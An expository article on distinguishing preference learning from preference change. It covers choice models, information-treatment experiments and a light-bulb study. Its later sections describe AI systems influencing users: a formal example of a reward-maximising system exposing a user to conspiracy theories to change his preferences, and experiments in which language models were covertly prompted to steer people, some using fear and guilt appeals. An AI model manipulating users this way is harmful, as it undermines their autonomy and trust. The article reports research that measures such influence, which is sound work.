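# Interventions and probes that separate preference learning from preference change

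## Two explanations for a changed choice

When a person starts choosing a different option, there are two main explanations. They may have learned something about the options or about what they enjoy, while their tastes stayed the same. Or their tastes may have changed. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued over the difference. It matters in practice because anyone who advises or cares for another person has to decide whether the newer choice is a better guide to what that person wants or just a more recent one. A record of choices often fits both explanations, so researchers use probes, which are things they do to a person or ask of them because learning and preference change would lead to different responses.

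Suppose a listener chooses each evening between pop and jazz. They are familiar with pop and know that an evening of it is worth 5 to them on some scale of enjoyment. On Monday they choose pop. On Tuesday a friend plays a jazz record, but nobody logs the event. From Wednesday the listener chooses jazz.

In the learning explanation, jazz has a fixed worth to this listener, who does not yet know what it is. Suppose it is either 7 or 1, with equal chance. Their best estimate on Monday is then ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, so they choose pop, which is worth 5 to them. They then learn from the friend's record that jazz is worth 7, and switch to it.

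In the preference-change explanation, the listener has known jazz for years and knows that an evening of it is worth exactly 4 to them, so they have nothing left to learn about its value. Between Monday and Wednesday, its value to them rises to 7.

The log of choices is the same in both cases, pop and then jazz, and so are the numbers behind the choices, 4 and then 7. The cases differ in what could have happened, which a log of actual choices doesn't show. In the learning case, the record could have revealed a 1, and the listener would have stayed with pop.

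### Beliefs, tastes and two formulas

A belief is what a person takes to be true and how likely they think it is. A core preference is how much they value an outcome once they know its relevant features. Someone who favours the jazz channel because they think it has no adverts has a preference that depends on a belief, and they lose that preference if they stop believing it. Learning is a change in choices caused by a change in beliefs while core preferences stay fixed. Preference change is a change in choices caused by a change in the core preferences themselves, and is usually called drift when it is gradual.

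The beliefs that shift can be about the world or about oneself. A listener who expected solo piano on the jazz channel and discovers that it plays big bands has learned about the world. One who knew what the channel played, but not how much they would enjoy it, has learned about their own taste. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) gives the example of one of the three, who had always believed celeriac untasty, finally ate some, and liked it. On their reading, the person's taste had not changed.

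A person can learn about her tastes and her circumstances at the same time, and finish learning about one before the other. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) describes an undergraduate who is unsure whether she will end up in finance, technology, government, graduate school or a start-up, and which of these she would like. At the end of some year she works out what she likes. Her beliefs about where she will end up keep changing with every grade and internship until she graduates, so her choice of courses can keep changing long after she knows her tastes.

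We can write the two explanations as formulas using Uₜ(x), a person's working utility, which is the number they act on when they consider option x at time t.

Learning: Uₜ(x) = E[ u(x) | Iₜ ]

Change: Uₜ(x) = uₜ(x)

In the learning formula, u has no time index because it is fixed, though the person does not fully know it. Iₜ is everything they know by time t, and E[ … | Iₜ ] is the average of u(x) over the possibilities still open, so only a change in information can change that average. In the change formula, the utility itself has a time index, so the same option can be worth 4 on one day and 7 on another, even if the person understands it equally well on both days. Real people may both learn and change, in which case Uₜ(x) = E[ uₜ(x) | Iₜ ].

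*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) treats the learner as a special case of a person whose utility changes over time. Any sequence of a learner's estimates is also a possible sequence of changing tastes. But not every sequence of changing tastes could come from a rational learner, whose estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold tomorrow (the martingale property). Preference change can therefore fit more patterns of data than learning can, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

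### Why the record of choices does not settle it

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same record of choices. How far this holds for preference learning and preference change depends on how much the observer sees. Duraj and Frick et al. both find that the models are fully equivalent when people choose only once.

Choices over time help distinguish learning from changing tastes if there are enough of them. Frick and colleagues show that in simple repeated choices, such as between brands, learning produces what they call consumption inertia, meaning that a sizable share of the people who chose a brand in the first period choose it again in the next. Tastes that evolve without restriction need not produce this pattern. But their result assumes an analyst who knows how often each choice follows each history in a large population, across many different sets of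 options. Someone observing one listener has only a single sequence of choices, and that listener could be among those who switch even if the population shows inertia.

With finite data, the two explanations are harder to separate. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers people who share beliefs and receive information about an underlying state. The paper proves that if the model can explain a set of choices, it can also explain them with a state that never changes. Such data also cannot test whether people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. If the state is the listener's taste for jazz, a finite log cannot rule out that it was 7 all along.

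An experiment by Delaney and colleagues shows how often people can switch choices just because they are still learning what each option is worth to them. Over many rounds, 646 online participants spent a budget on goods named after made-up fruits. Each unit of a good earned a fixed number of points, which converted to dollars. Participants started with a noisy guess at each good's value and learned the true value once they bought a unit. They reversed their choices, mostly in early rounds. Because the values were fixed, none of these reversals could be a change of taste. Choices later settled even though some goods remained untried, so steady choices don't prove that people know their tastes. Because the values were also assigned by the experimenters, the experiment cannot show how often switches outside the laboratory come from learning.

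Even if an observer assumes that a person is a learner with fixed tastes, watching their choices can reveal only so much. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a predictor, such as a film recommender, that sees what a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. They first assume only that the person's average shortfall against the best single option shrinks to zero over time. The predictor can then do well at naming the best option by guessing whatever the person chose last. But it cannot reliably recover how much the person values each option, because for any method of prediction there is some learner on whom the total error grows at a constant rate. In the pop and jazz case, it could find out that jazz beats pop but not that the score is 7 to 5. The predictor can do better under a strong assumption about how people err. If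 the person keeps choosing inferior options now and then, at rates that reflect their estimated values, and those estimates converge on the truth, then the frequencies carry information about the size of the gap.

An intervention can do better because it creates a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices. Suppose we play the jazz record on Monday, before any switch. The listener who did not know their own taste finds that jazz is worth 7 to them and switches that evening. The listener who already knew that jazz was worth 4 to them learns nothing new and goes back to pop, unless the evening itself changes their taste.

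### Other causes of the same switch

A choice can switch from pop to jazz for reasons other than preference learning or preference change. A probe that doesn't account for those reasons will misclassify such a switch as learning or change.

The listener may have pressed the wrong button or misjudged what would please them. An observer who assumes competence will take these mistakes as evidence of what the listener wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention the inference that a weak chess player is trying to lose. More generally, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are; the observer has to assume something about one to infer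 the other.

Choices can also change because of noise. People answer the same question differently on different days even when nothing relevant has happened in between. The rate at which they do so, called retest noise, is the baseline for any claim that a choice has changed. In the made-up fruit experiment, participants picked the bundle that was best by their own current information only 61% of the time. The other choices were a mix of deliberate sampling and error.

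Satiation can change a choice by lowering the value of the usual option. After a month of pop, another evening of it may be worth 3 instead of 5, so the listener chooses jazz, whose value is still 4. A break from pop should restore its value to 5, so it is useful to check which option's value changed as well as which option was chosen. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such cases should be called preference change, since a person who doesn't want breakfast just after eating it hasn't stopped liking breakfast.

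Habit is harder to classify as preference learning or preference change. After choosing jazz a few times, the listener may keep choosing it because doing so has become easy, or because choosing it has raised their opinion of it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) survey the evidence in *Constructive Alignment* and report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less. Psychologists first explained this as a way to reduce the discomfort of a hard choice. Later researchers found the effect mostly where the initial preference was weak or uncertain, and attributed part of it to people drawing conclusions about themselves from what they had done. So part of what looks like preference change may be learning. Frick and colleagues set the problem aside in their main model by assuming that past choices do not affect present utility.

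Finally, the circumstances may have changed. The pop subscription may cost more, or the listener may be tired. Kanwal and Tran list hunger, arousal and scarcity among the conditions that shift what people want. They also include how close the moment of choice is, because people who plan to wait for a larger reward often take the smaller one when it is within reach. They count all of these as preference dynamics. But treating a passing state as a circumstance is more useful for telling learning from change, because a researcher can restore the earlier state and see whether the old choice returns.

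When records pool many people, the mix of people is also a circumstance that can affect the recorded choices. Frick and colleagues give a stylised case of two schools. At one, parents can choose between home care, an expensive private centre and a cheap after-school programme, and 30% choose the private centre. At the other, parents have only the first two options, and 20% choose the private centre. Different kinds of parents chose the two schools, which can explain the gap without anyone's preferences having changed. If the parents were alike, adding the cheap programme would seem to have made the private centre more popular, which would be odd for any single parent.

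### Whether core preferences change at all

Some economists would say that preference change is never needed to explain a changed choice. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and explaining every difference in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. One of their main examples is Alfred Marshall's claim that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it. Stigler and Becker reply that people value appreciation of music rather than hours of it, and produce that appreciation from listening time and a stock of skill, called consumption capital. Past listening builds the stock, so each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce and the person consumes more of it, while their utility function stays the same.

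The same explanation applies to heroin, but with the effect reversed. The user values euphoria, but each dose reduces their capacity to produce it, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only slightly in response, heroin use rises even as euphoria declines, with no change in the user's tastes.

On this account, the jazz listener has become better at appreciating jazz. The value of an evening of jazz has risen from 4 to 7, while a unit of appreciation is worth the same as before. This counts as a preference change if the options are described as evenings of jazz, but not if they are described as units of appreciation.

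Philosophers who hold that some preference changes are fundamental object to this freedom of description. A fine enough description can nearly always identify something the person wanted all along, but a stable-taste model isn't true just because it can be built, and its plausibility has to be weighed against that of other models. In the heroin case, there is a known physical route by which the drug could alter what a person wants, since it acts on the nervous system in which their wants reside. Growing up may work in a similar way. Stable tastes are also not always the simpler assumption, because they require hidden goods such as euphoria, plus whatever assumptions about demand are needed to make the model fit the behavior.

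Information can cause a change of taste without giving a reason for it. Someone who hears that the friend who played them jazz has died may never want to hear jazz again, even though they have learned nothing about the music or how much they used to enjoy it. A probe therefore needs to show more than a response to news to establish that a person was learning in the sense used here.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they defend it by what it explains. It is a good research habit, because "their tastes changed" is too easy an explanation for any puzzle. But experiments cannot test it as a universal claim, since its defenders can account for any result by redescribing the options. Probes test the narrower claim that a person's valuation of a particular option, described in a way fixed beforehand, changed when their knowledge of it did not. The critics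 have the stronger case that this sometimes happens, though how often it happens is an empirical question.

### What follows for an AI system that serves the listener

Suppose an AI system picks the listener's music. If the listener has learned something true since Monday, the system should follow Wednesday's choice, because the listener would have agreed with it on Monday given the same facts. If their taste has changed instead, they already knew jazz on Monday and preferred pop. Neither choice is better informed, so it matters who or what caused the change.

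The system itself may cause a change in preference. Kanwal and Tran open with a weekend of YouTube recommendations that turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. The listener may have found music they would always have loved, or the recommendations may have created the taste. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form. They discuss an account on which influence below the level of awareness is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. Applying these distinctions requires first establishing that a preference changed.

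The best-known formal model of the problem does not distinguish between the two explanations. Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step for reward, to a dynamic-reward version. The reward for moving from world state s to s′ by action a is R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's actions can change the parameter θ as well as s. Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Our listener's move from 4 to 7 is therefore a change in θ under either explanation.

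In one of the model's examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will always expose him if it looks more than two steps ahead. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired on the couch, into exercise that she resents beforehand and welcomes once energised. The two examples are mathematically identical, but many readers will approve of one and not the other, so the reason for the difference must lie outside the formal structure.

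Carroll and colleagues deliberately group beliefs, moods and biases with tastes. Current methods of inferring rewards from behaviour pick up all of these, and θ in their model stands for whatever those methods infer. They add that it seems strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward, and that beliefs should be modelled separately. A designer who did so would also have to choose which beliefs to use when scoring outcomes. The designer could, for instance, score outcomes by how the person would judge them with correct beliefs, so that the system gains nothing by deceiving the person. To apply such a rule to the listener, the designer would first have to know which part of θ had changed.

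## Supplying information and watching whether the choice moves

If a person switched because they learned something, the same facts should also change the choice of someone who has not yet heard them. Information treatments rely on this prediction. Researchers give a piece of information to randomly chosen people and compare their later beliefs and choices with those of people who received other information or none. Economists have used the method to study topics including inflation, vaccination and the choice of a university degree. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews how to do it well.

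### From the message to the choice

Our listener can learn little from a written message about how much they would enjoy jazz, so suppose instead that they are unsure what the jazz channel will play. They know that an evening of big bands is worth 7 to them and an evening of solo piano is worth 1, and they think the channel is equally likely to play either. An evening of jazz is again worth 4 to them on average, and an evening of pop is worth 5.

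Researchers recruit a few hundred such listeners and ask them how likely the channel is to play big bands. The average answer is 50%. The researchers pick half the listeners at random and show them the channel's programme, which has big bands on nine evenings out of ten. When they repeat the question, the informed listeners say 80% and the others still say 50%. The researchers then ask everyone what an evening of jazz is worth to them and let them choose a channel.

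If the programme only changed beliefs, the informed listeners should now value jazz at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, which is 1.8 more than before. Suppose they actually value it at 6.3, while the control group stays at 4. The shift then has two parts:

Shift in value = change in belief × (value of big bands − value of piano) + remainder

2.3 = 0.3 × (7 − 1) + 0.5

Beliefs about the programme account for 1.8 of the shift. The remaining 0.5 could come from a better mood, a wish to please the researchers, some other belief that the programme changed, or a real change in taste. For this subtraction, the researchers need the values 7 and 1, which they can get by asking what each kind of evening would be worth if the listener were sure of getting it. If they ask again after the message and the answers have changed, that is more direct evidence of a change in taste than the remaining 0.5 is.

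Many economists treat the random message as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that affects the choice only through the belief, and divide the change in behaviour by the change in belief. Bottan and Perez-Truglia, for example, used this method to estimate that raising homeowners' expected price growth by one percentage point makes them 2.5 percentage points less likely to sell within six months. Because the method assumes that the change in belief explains the whole change in behaviour, it can't show whether tastes changed too. Haaland and colleagues warn that this assumption may also fail because one message can change several beliefs.

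Another check uses the differences in what people believed beforehand. Haaland and colleagues give an equation for how far a message moves beliefs:

Updatingᵢ = β₀ + β₁ Treatmentᵢ × Gapᵢ + β₂ Treatmentᵢ + β₃ Gapᵢ + εᵢ

Updating is person i's later belief minus their earlier one. Treatment is 1 if they received the message and 0 otherwise. Gap is the figure in the message minus their earlier belief, which for our listeners is 90 − 50 = 40 points. The learning rate, β₁, is the share of the gap that the message closes. β₃ allows for people in the control group who move towards the true figure anyway, perhaps because they think harder the second time, and ε is the variation left unexplained. Our listeners moved 30 of the 40 points, so their learning rate is 0.75. Real rates are usually lower. In the experiments that Haaland and colleagues review, a professional forecast produced a rate of 0.39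 for expected inflation and 0.32 for the expected chance of a recession.

The same equation works with the value of jazz on the left-hand side. β₂ then estimates the message's effect on people whose earlier belief matched it. They had little to learn from the programme, so if they now value jazz more than similar people in the control group do, the message probably did something besides inform them.

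### Testing a switch that has already happened

The experiment above shows how a message affects people who have not yet switched. To find out why a particular listener switched last week, researchers can adapt the experiment in three ways.

| Probe | Prediction if the listener learned | Prediction if the listener's taste changed |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fresh, comparable pop listener the news that the switcher has received since Monday | The fresh listener switches to jazz | The fresh listener stays with pop |
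| Give switchers and non-switchers all the relevant facts | The two groups come to choose alike | The gap between them remains |
| Withdraw the news | The switcher returns to pop | The switcher stays with jazz |

The fresh listener has to resemble the switcher as they were on Monday, in tastes as well as beliefs. This is hard to arrange when the switcher learned about their own taste. If the switcher discovered that jazz was worth 7 to them, another person learns little from this about how much they would value jazz themselves, and may need to hear it to find out. The researchers also need to know what the switcher heard. If the fresh listener does switch, this shows that the news is enough to cause a switch. The news could still have worked through mood or values, so the researchers should check that the listener's beliefs changed too.

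If all the facts are shared, there is no need to know which one mattered. But any remaining gap in choices is ambiguous, because switchers and non-switchers may have had different tastes all along. Comparing groups that differ only by chance is safer, such as listeners who won or lost a lottery for a free month of jazz. Even then, the switchers may know things about jazz that they can't put into words, or that nobody thought to include.

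Researchers can avoid comparing different people by withdrawing the news. Suppose the channel announces that it misprinted the programme. A listener who relied on it should go back to expecting an even chance of big bands, valuing jazz at 4, and choosing pop. But they may have heard a week of big bands by then and learn little from the announcement. They may also disbelieve it. A listener who still expects big bands and still chooses jazz shows no sign of a changed taste, so the researchers have to measure beliefs again after the withdrawal.

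Researchers also need information that they can honestly withdraw. They could use what Haaland and colleagues call a probabilistic information treatment, in which participants know that a message is true with some stated probability and is otherwise the opposite of the truth. The researchers could later tell each participant whether their message was true. However, participants find such messages artificial, and the uncertainty makes it easier for them to believe what they like.

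### Recovering beliefs and tastes from choices alone

All of these designs depend on asking people what they believe. Choices alone usually cannot reveal it, even if the observer sees every choice a person would make between bets. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains why. In the standard model, a person values a bet f at

Σ μ(s) uₛ(f(s))

where s is a possible state of the world, μ(s) is the probability the person gives it, and uₛ is the value they place on outcomes in that state. Only the product of μ and u affects the choice. If we double the probability of one state relative to another and halve the relative value of outcomes in it, every choice stays the same.

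Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money is worth twice as much to her when he is well and they can enjoy it together, she must think the chance is about 82%. Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't show which is the case, because the payment is itself a bet on his recovery.

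Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that an analyst can use information treatments to recover both a person's beliefs and utilities that vary with the state. The analyst needs to see how often the person makes each choice under two treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. A single treatment is enough if the analyst knows the signal structure, which is how likely each message is in each state.

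A hypothetical example of a loan officer shows why a second treatment helps. The officer knows that half of all applicants would default. After reading a short credit report, the officer thinks default is 60% likely for half of the applicants and 40% likely for the other half. A detailed report moves these beliefs to 80% and 20%. An analyst infers the beliefs from the loan terms the officer accepts, but wrongly assumes that the officer weighs losses and gains equally, when the officer weighs losses twice as heavily.

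The analyst therefore overstates the odds of default by a factor of two. With the short report, beliefs of 60% and 40% look like 75% and 57%, which average 66%. With the detailed report, beliefs of 80% and 20% look like 89% and 33%, which average 61%. No rational learner could have these apparent beliefs, because by the martingale property both averages must equal the officer's belief before any report arrives. The two averages agree, at 50%, only if the analyst assumes that losses count double. The analyst can therefore use the mismatch to infer how much the officer dislikes losses, which is a taste, and the corrected figures to infer the officer's beliefs.

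For our listener, the two treatments could be a short and a detailed programme note, each sent on many evenings. An analyst could do this before and after the switch and compare the utilities and beliefs. If only the beliefs had changed, the listener learned, but if the utilities had changed, so had their taste. The method needs a great many choices, and the listener's tastes must stay constant during each round of measurement. Tsakas makes a related point about Lu's method, which suits repeated decisions such as hiring, lending and medical advice but cannot be used for a one-off event like the husband's illness.

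Tsakas's own method needs only a few answers. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug instead of a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. The researcher asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. She has no stake in either answer, because once his health is settled she doesn't care which he took. Say she answers 80% and 40%. Only a 25% overall chance of recovery fits these answers, since 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. So she gives him a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial. A researcher could use this method before and after someone's choices change, to measure their beliefs about an outcome they care about.

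### Where the simple rule fails

A shift in choice after an information treatment doesn't necessarily mean the person learned, and a shift without information doesn't necessarily mean their taste drifted.

People often learn without being told anything, as the listener did from the friend's record and Delaney and colleagues' participants did by buying the made-up fruits. They can also learn by thinking. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models someone who, before choosing, gathers information about the world and contemplates how to evaluate the options. An observer who saw no new information arrive before the choice changed would mistake the result of that contemplation for drift.

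*Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2015) shows that an analyst who never sees a person's private information can still recover it from the pattern of their choices, because better-informed people make more varied choices. But the model attributes this variation to information, so applying it to a listener whose tastes may have changed assumes that they haven't. It is more practical to ask the person at regular intervals what they believe and what they have heard, tried or thought over since the last time.

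A message can also change a choice without teaching anything. When Chetty, Looney and Kroft posted tax-inclusive prices in a supermarket, shoppers responded to them. Their surveys suggest that shoppers already knew about the tax and that the labels drew their attention to it. Under the simple rule, this counts as learning, but neither the shoppers' beliefs nor their tastes need have changed. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) cites later work by Conlon in which information both shifted beliefs and redirected attention. Messages can also affect mood or values, as news of the friend's death might put the listener off jazz. Similarly, in the model by Dillenberger and colleagues, the value a person places on an outcome in a given state can depend on the information they chose to get.

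A choice that doesn't change is just as easy to misread. The person may not have believed the message, or may have known it already. Rafkin and colleagues found that people revised their beliefs about coronavirus deaths less when the researchers highlighted the government's earlier inconsistency. A message can also move people in opposite directions. Cruces and colleagues told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had overestimated their position and others had underestimated it, so the average response could be close to zero even if everyone learned. A person can also learn something, but not enough to switch. If the programme raises the expected value of jazz from 4 to 4.8, our listener still chooses pop.

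### Isolating the effect of beliefs

Haaland and colleagues recommend remedies that deal with most of these problems. Measuring beliefs before and after the message shows whether people already knew it and whether they believed it. Asking how much they trust the source helps explain why a belief did not change. Researchers should also ask about related beliefs, because people infer more than the message states. Coibion and colleagues gave people information about inflation and found that they also changed their expectations of economic growth. Our listeners might infer from a big-band programme that the channel has a larger budget and better sound. That would also be learning, but it would be counted in the remainder unless researchers asked about it.

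An active control group, which gets a different message on the same subject, helps cancel out the effects of attention and mood. Roth and Wohlfart, for example, gave two groups different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. Both groups thought about recessions and heard from an expert, so a difference in their later plans is more likely to come from the difference in the forecasts. An active control also reveals the effect of beliefs on people who were already roughly right, whereas a comparison with an uninformed group depends mostly on people with large misperceptions. Sometimes, though, there is only one true message, and a second would deceive people.

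A delayed follow-up, usually one to eight weeks later, removes effects that fade quickly, such as a recently seen number staying in mind. But beliefs also fade. The learning rate fell from 0.18 to 0.13 after two months in the house-price experiment by Armona and colleagues, and from 0.32 to 0.13 after two weeks in Roth and Wohlfart's recession experiment. A shift in choice that persists at follow-up is weak evidence of learning, because a changed taste would also last. If the belief has faded but the choice hasn't, habit or taste becomes the more likely explanation.

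People may also choose what they think the researchers want, an experimenter demand effect. To check for this, researchers can repeat the questions in a follow-up that looks like an unrelated study, or observe decisions that cost participants real money. De Quidt and colleagues proposed measuring the effect by telling some participants outright how the researchers expect them to act and seeing how far they comply. In surveys on economics and politics, people responded only moderately. Haaland and colleagues conclude that demand effects are often small online but could matter more on sensitive subjects.

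Even a well-designed message usually changes beliefs more than choices. Kuziemko and colleagues made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that income inequality had risen, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Alesina and colleagues raised the perceived chance that a poor child stays poor by 9.7 points and found essentially no average effect on policy preferences. Haaland and Roth's experiment on low-skilled immigration is an exception. Research evidence made people more optimistic about the effect of this immigration on jobs by 17.1% of a standard deviation, and more favourable to the immigration itself by 14.1% of a standard deviation.

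If new information changes a belief but not the choice, that is more informative than knowing only that the choice didn't change. It suggests that the choice did not rest on that belief, though it may rest on others. But a small sample can miss a real effect. Haaland and colleagues advise at least 700 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 15% of a standard deviation. If 30% of participants are likely to drop out before a follow-up, each group should start with 1,000. Observing a single listener is far less precise.

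### An experiment with light bulbs

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used information to separate belief from taste in a real market. Compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter as much electricity as incandescent bulbs and saved about $5 a year each, but in 2010 Americans had them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Either buyers did not know or think about the savings, or they knew about the savings but disliked the bulbs.

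The main experiment ran online with 1,533 people from a nationally representative panel. Each had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents, both of which normally cost about $4. Most participants made 15 choices at different relative prices, read two screens of information, and made the 15 choices again. Participants paid for the bulbs they had picked in one randomly selected choice and received them by post. The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. A quiz then tested their understanding, and 89% eventually typed the right answer. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and about trends in sales.

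Before receiving the information, people were willing to pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. The treatment raised this premium by $2.30 relative to the control group. At equal prices, 77% of informed people chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. About 90% of the control group changed their valuation by no more than $2, if at all, which gives a rough measure of retest noise.

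The experiment had several checks for demand effects. Some treated participants also read about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up, so they had less reason to think the researchers were promoting the bulbs. Their valuations rose by about as much as those of participants who saw only the savings. When Allcott and Taubinsky asked participants what the study was for, the answers varied widely. The researchers also let one group skip the first round of choices, in case people had stuck to their earlier answers to seem consistent, and found no sign of this.

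The evidence on beliefs is less clear. Allcott and Taubinsky asked people to estimate the savings only after the experiment. The treatment raised the median estimate, and about 30% of the treated group gave a roughly correct figure. The effect on willingness to pay was 34% larger among these people, as we would expect if people were learning from the treatment. But estimates varied so much that the average effect on beliefs was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the $2.30 came from new beliefs and how much from attention to costs that people already knew about.

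Nearly a quarter of informed people still chose incandescents at equal prices. If that choice reflects taste, a ban on incandescents would hurt them, and Allcott and Taubinsky estimate a net loss of $0.44 per package sold. The estimate assumes that the information is a "pure nudge", which corrects ignorance and inattention and does nothing else, and that informed buyers make no other mistakes. Allcott and Taubinsky regard the pure-nudge assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. A preference that persists after one message is also not always a core preference, because people might, for instance, undervalue a saving that arrives in many small amounts, even after someone adds it up for them. In an illustrative calculation that assumes a large group of buyers makes some such mistake, the ban produces a gain of $1.22 per package.

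A second experiment, in four home-improvement stores, found no clear effect of information. Research assistants gave 1,087 shoppers a short survey and a discount coupon, and showed a random half of them the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. The information raised the share who bought fluorescent bulbs by 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8. An extra 20% discount raised it by about 10 points, so shoppers were willing to switch bulbs. The store displays may already have told them about energy costs, or the crowded aisle may have distracted them. The information may also have changed how much they valued the bulbs without changing what they bought. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the average valuation among people close to switching could rise by $2 while market share stayed the same. To detect learning of this kind, researchers have to measure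 how much people value each option as well as which one they choose.

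## Separating facts from other influence when an AI does the talking

In an information treatment, researchers write the message, so they know what each person has read. An AI system composes its messages during the conversation. Besides supplying facts, it can choose which facts to stress, answer objections, tell stories, flatter, and get things wrong. When a conversation with an AI changes what someone believes or wants, researchers need to ask how much of that change the same facts would have produced without the AI.

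Suppose our listener asks a music assistant about the jazz channel and afterwards values an evening of jazz at 6.5. A similar listener who only reads the facts from that chat values it at 5.8. A third, who chats with the assistant about cooking, still values it at 4. We can then split the effect of the conversation in two:

Shift after the conversation = shift after the same facts as text + remainder

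2.5 = 1.8 + 0.7

Experiments estimate the two parts by comparing an ordinary persuasive chat with other treatments.

| Comparison treatment | What a difference from the ordinary chat would suggest |
|---|---|
| Static text with the same content | The dialogue, or the AI as a source, adds something to the facts |
| An AI told only to give facts | The attempt to persuade adds something |
| An AI told to persuade without facts | The facts matter, and whatever effect is left came from something else |
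| An AI that announces its aim | People respond differently when they know the AI wants to change their minds |

Matching the text to a chat is hard because the chat responds to what the person says. Researchers would have to write the matching text afterwards, from the transcript. The experiments below instead used separately written texts, usually much shorter than the chats.

### Information cards and steered chats

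*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared chats with Gemini 3 Pro to static information cards. Its nine studies covered three domains and had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In public policy, participants considered whether to support a policy. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleep aid that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy, and a slower one with few side effects.

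Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards with arguments favouring one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with a model that had a covert goal of moving them to one side. Under explicit steering, the prompt told the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, the prompt did not tell the model to use such cues, and it instructed the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

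Everyone then gave their view again and faced two decisions. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other was whether to donate part of their bonus, stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table shows how often people acted, and how many of those who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model changed sides.

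| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
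| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chats had their largest advantage over the cards in finance. In health, only explicit steering changed more minds than the cards did. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, 50% of those who had the non-explicit chat moved at least halfway to full preference for it, compared with 58% of those who saw the cards. Effects on action were smaller than effects on belief. The chats led more people to sign petitions and invest their bonus, but the differences in the other four decisions were too small to distinguish from chance.

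The gap between chat and cards is only a rough estimate of the influence that doesn't come from facts. The cards supported the same position as the model but did not contain the same facts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the technical details may have led people in the finance studies to engage with them more deeply, which would be learning. The gap also depends on how persuasive the cards are. In health, the researchers presented the cards as reviews from a focus group, and these cards changed more beliefs than those in the other domains, so the chat had less room to add anything.

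Comparing the two kinds of steering avoids this problem because both groups chatted with the same model. In the policy studies, an automated judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often. Explicit steering was clearly more effective only in finance, where it strengthened more people's existing views, and in health, where it changed more people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, but the model may have used them more on people who were resisting.

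### A conversation against a written message

Two other research groups compared conversations with an AI to single messages written by one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Some participants discussed a political issue with a model, and others read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points more than reading a message from GPT-4o, which made conversation 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%.

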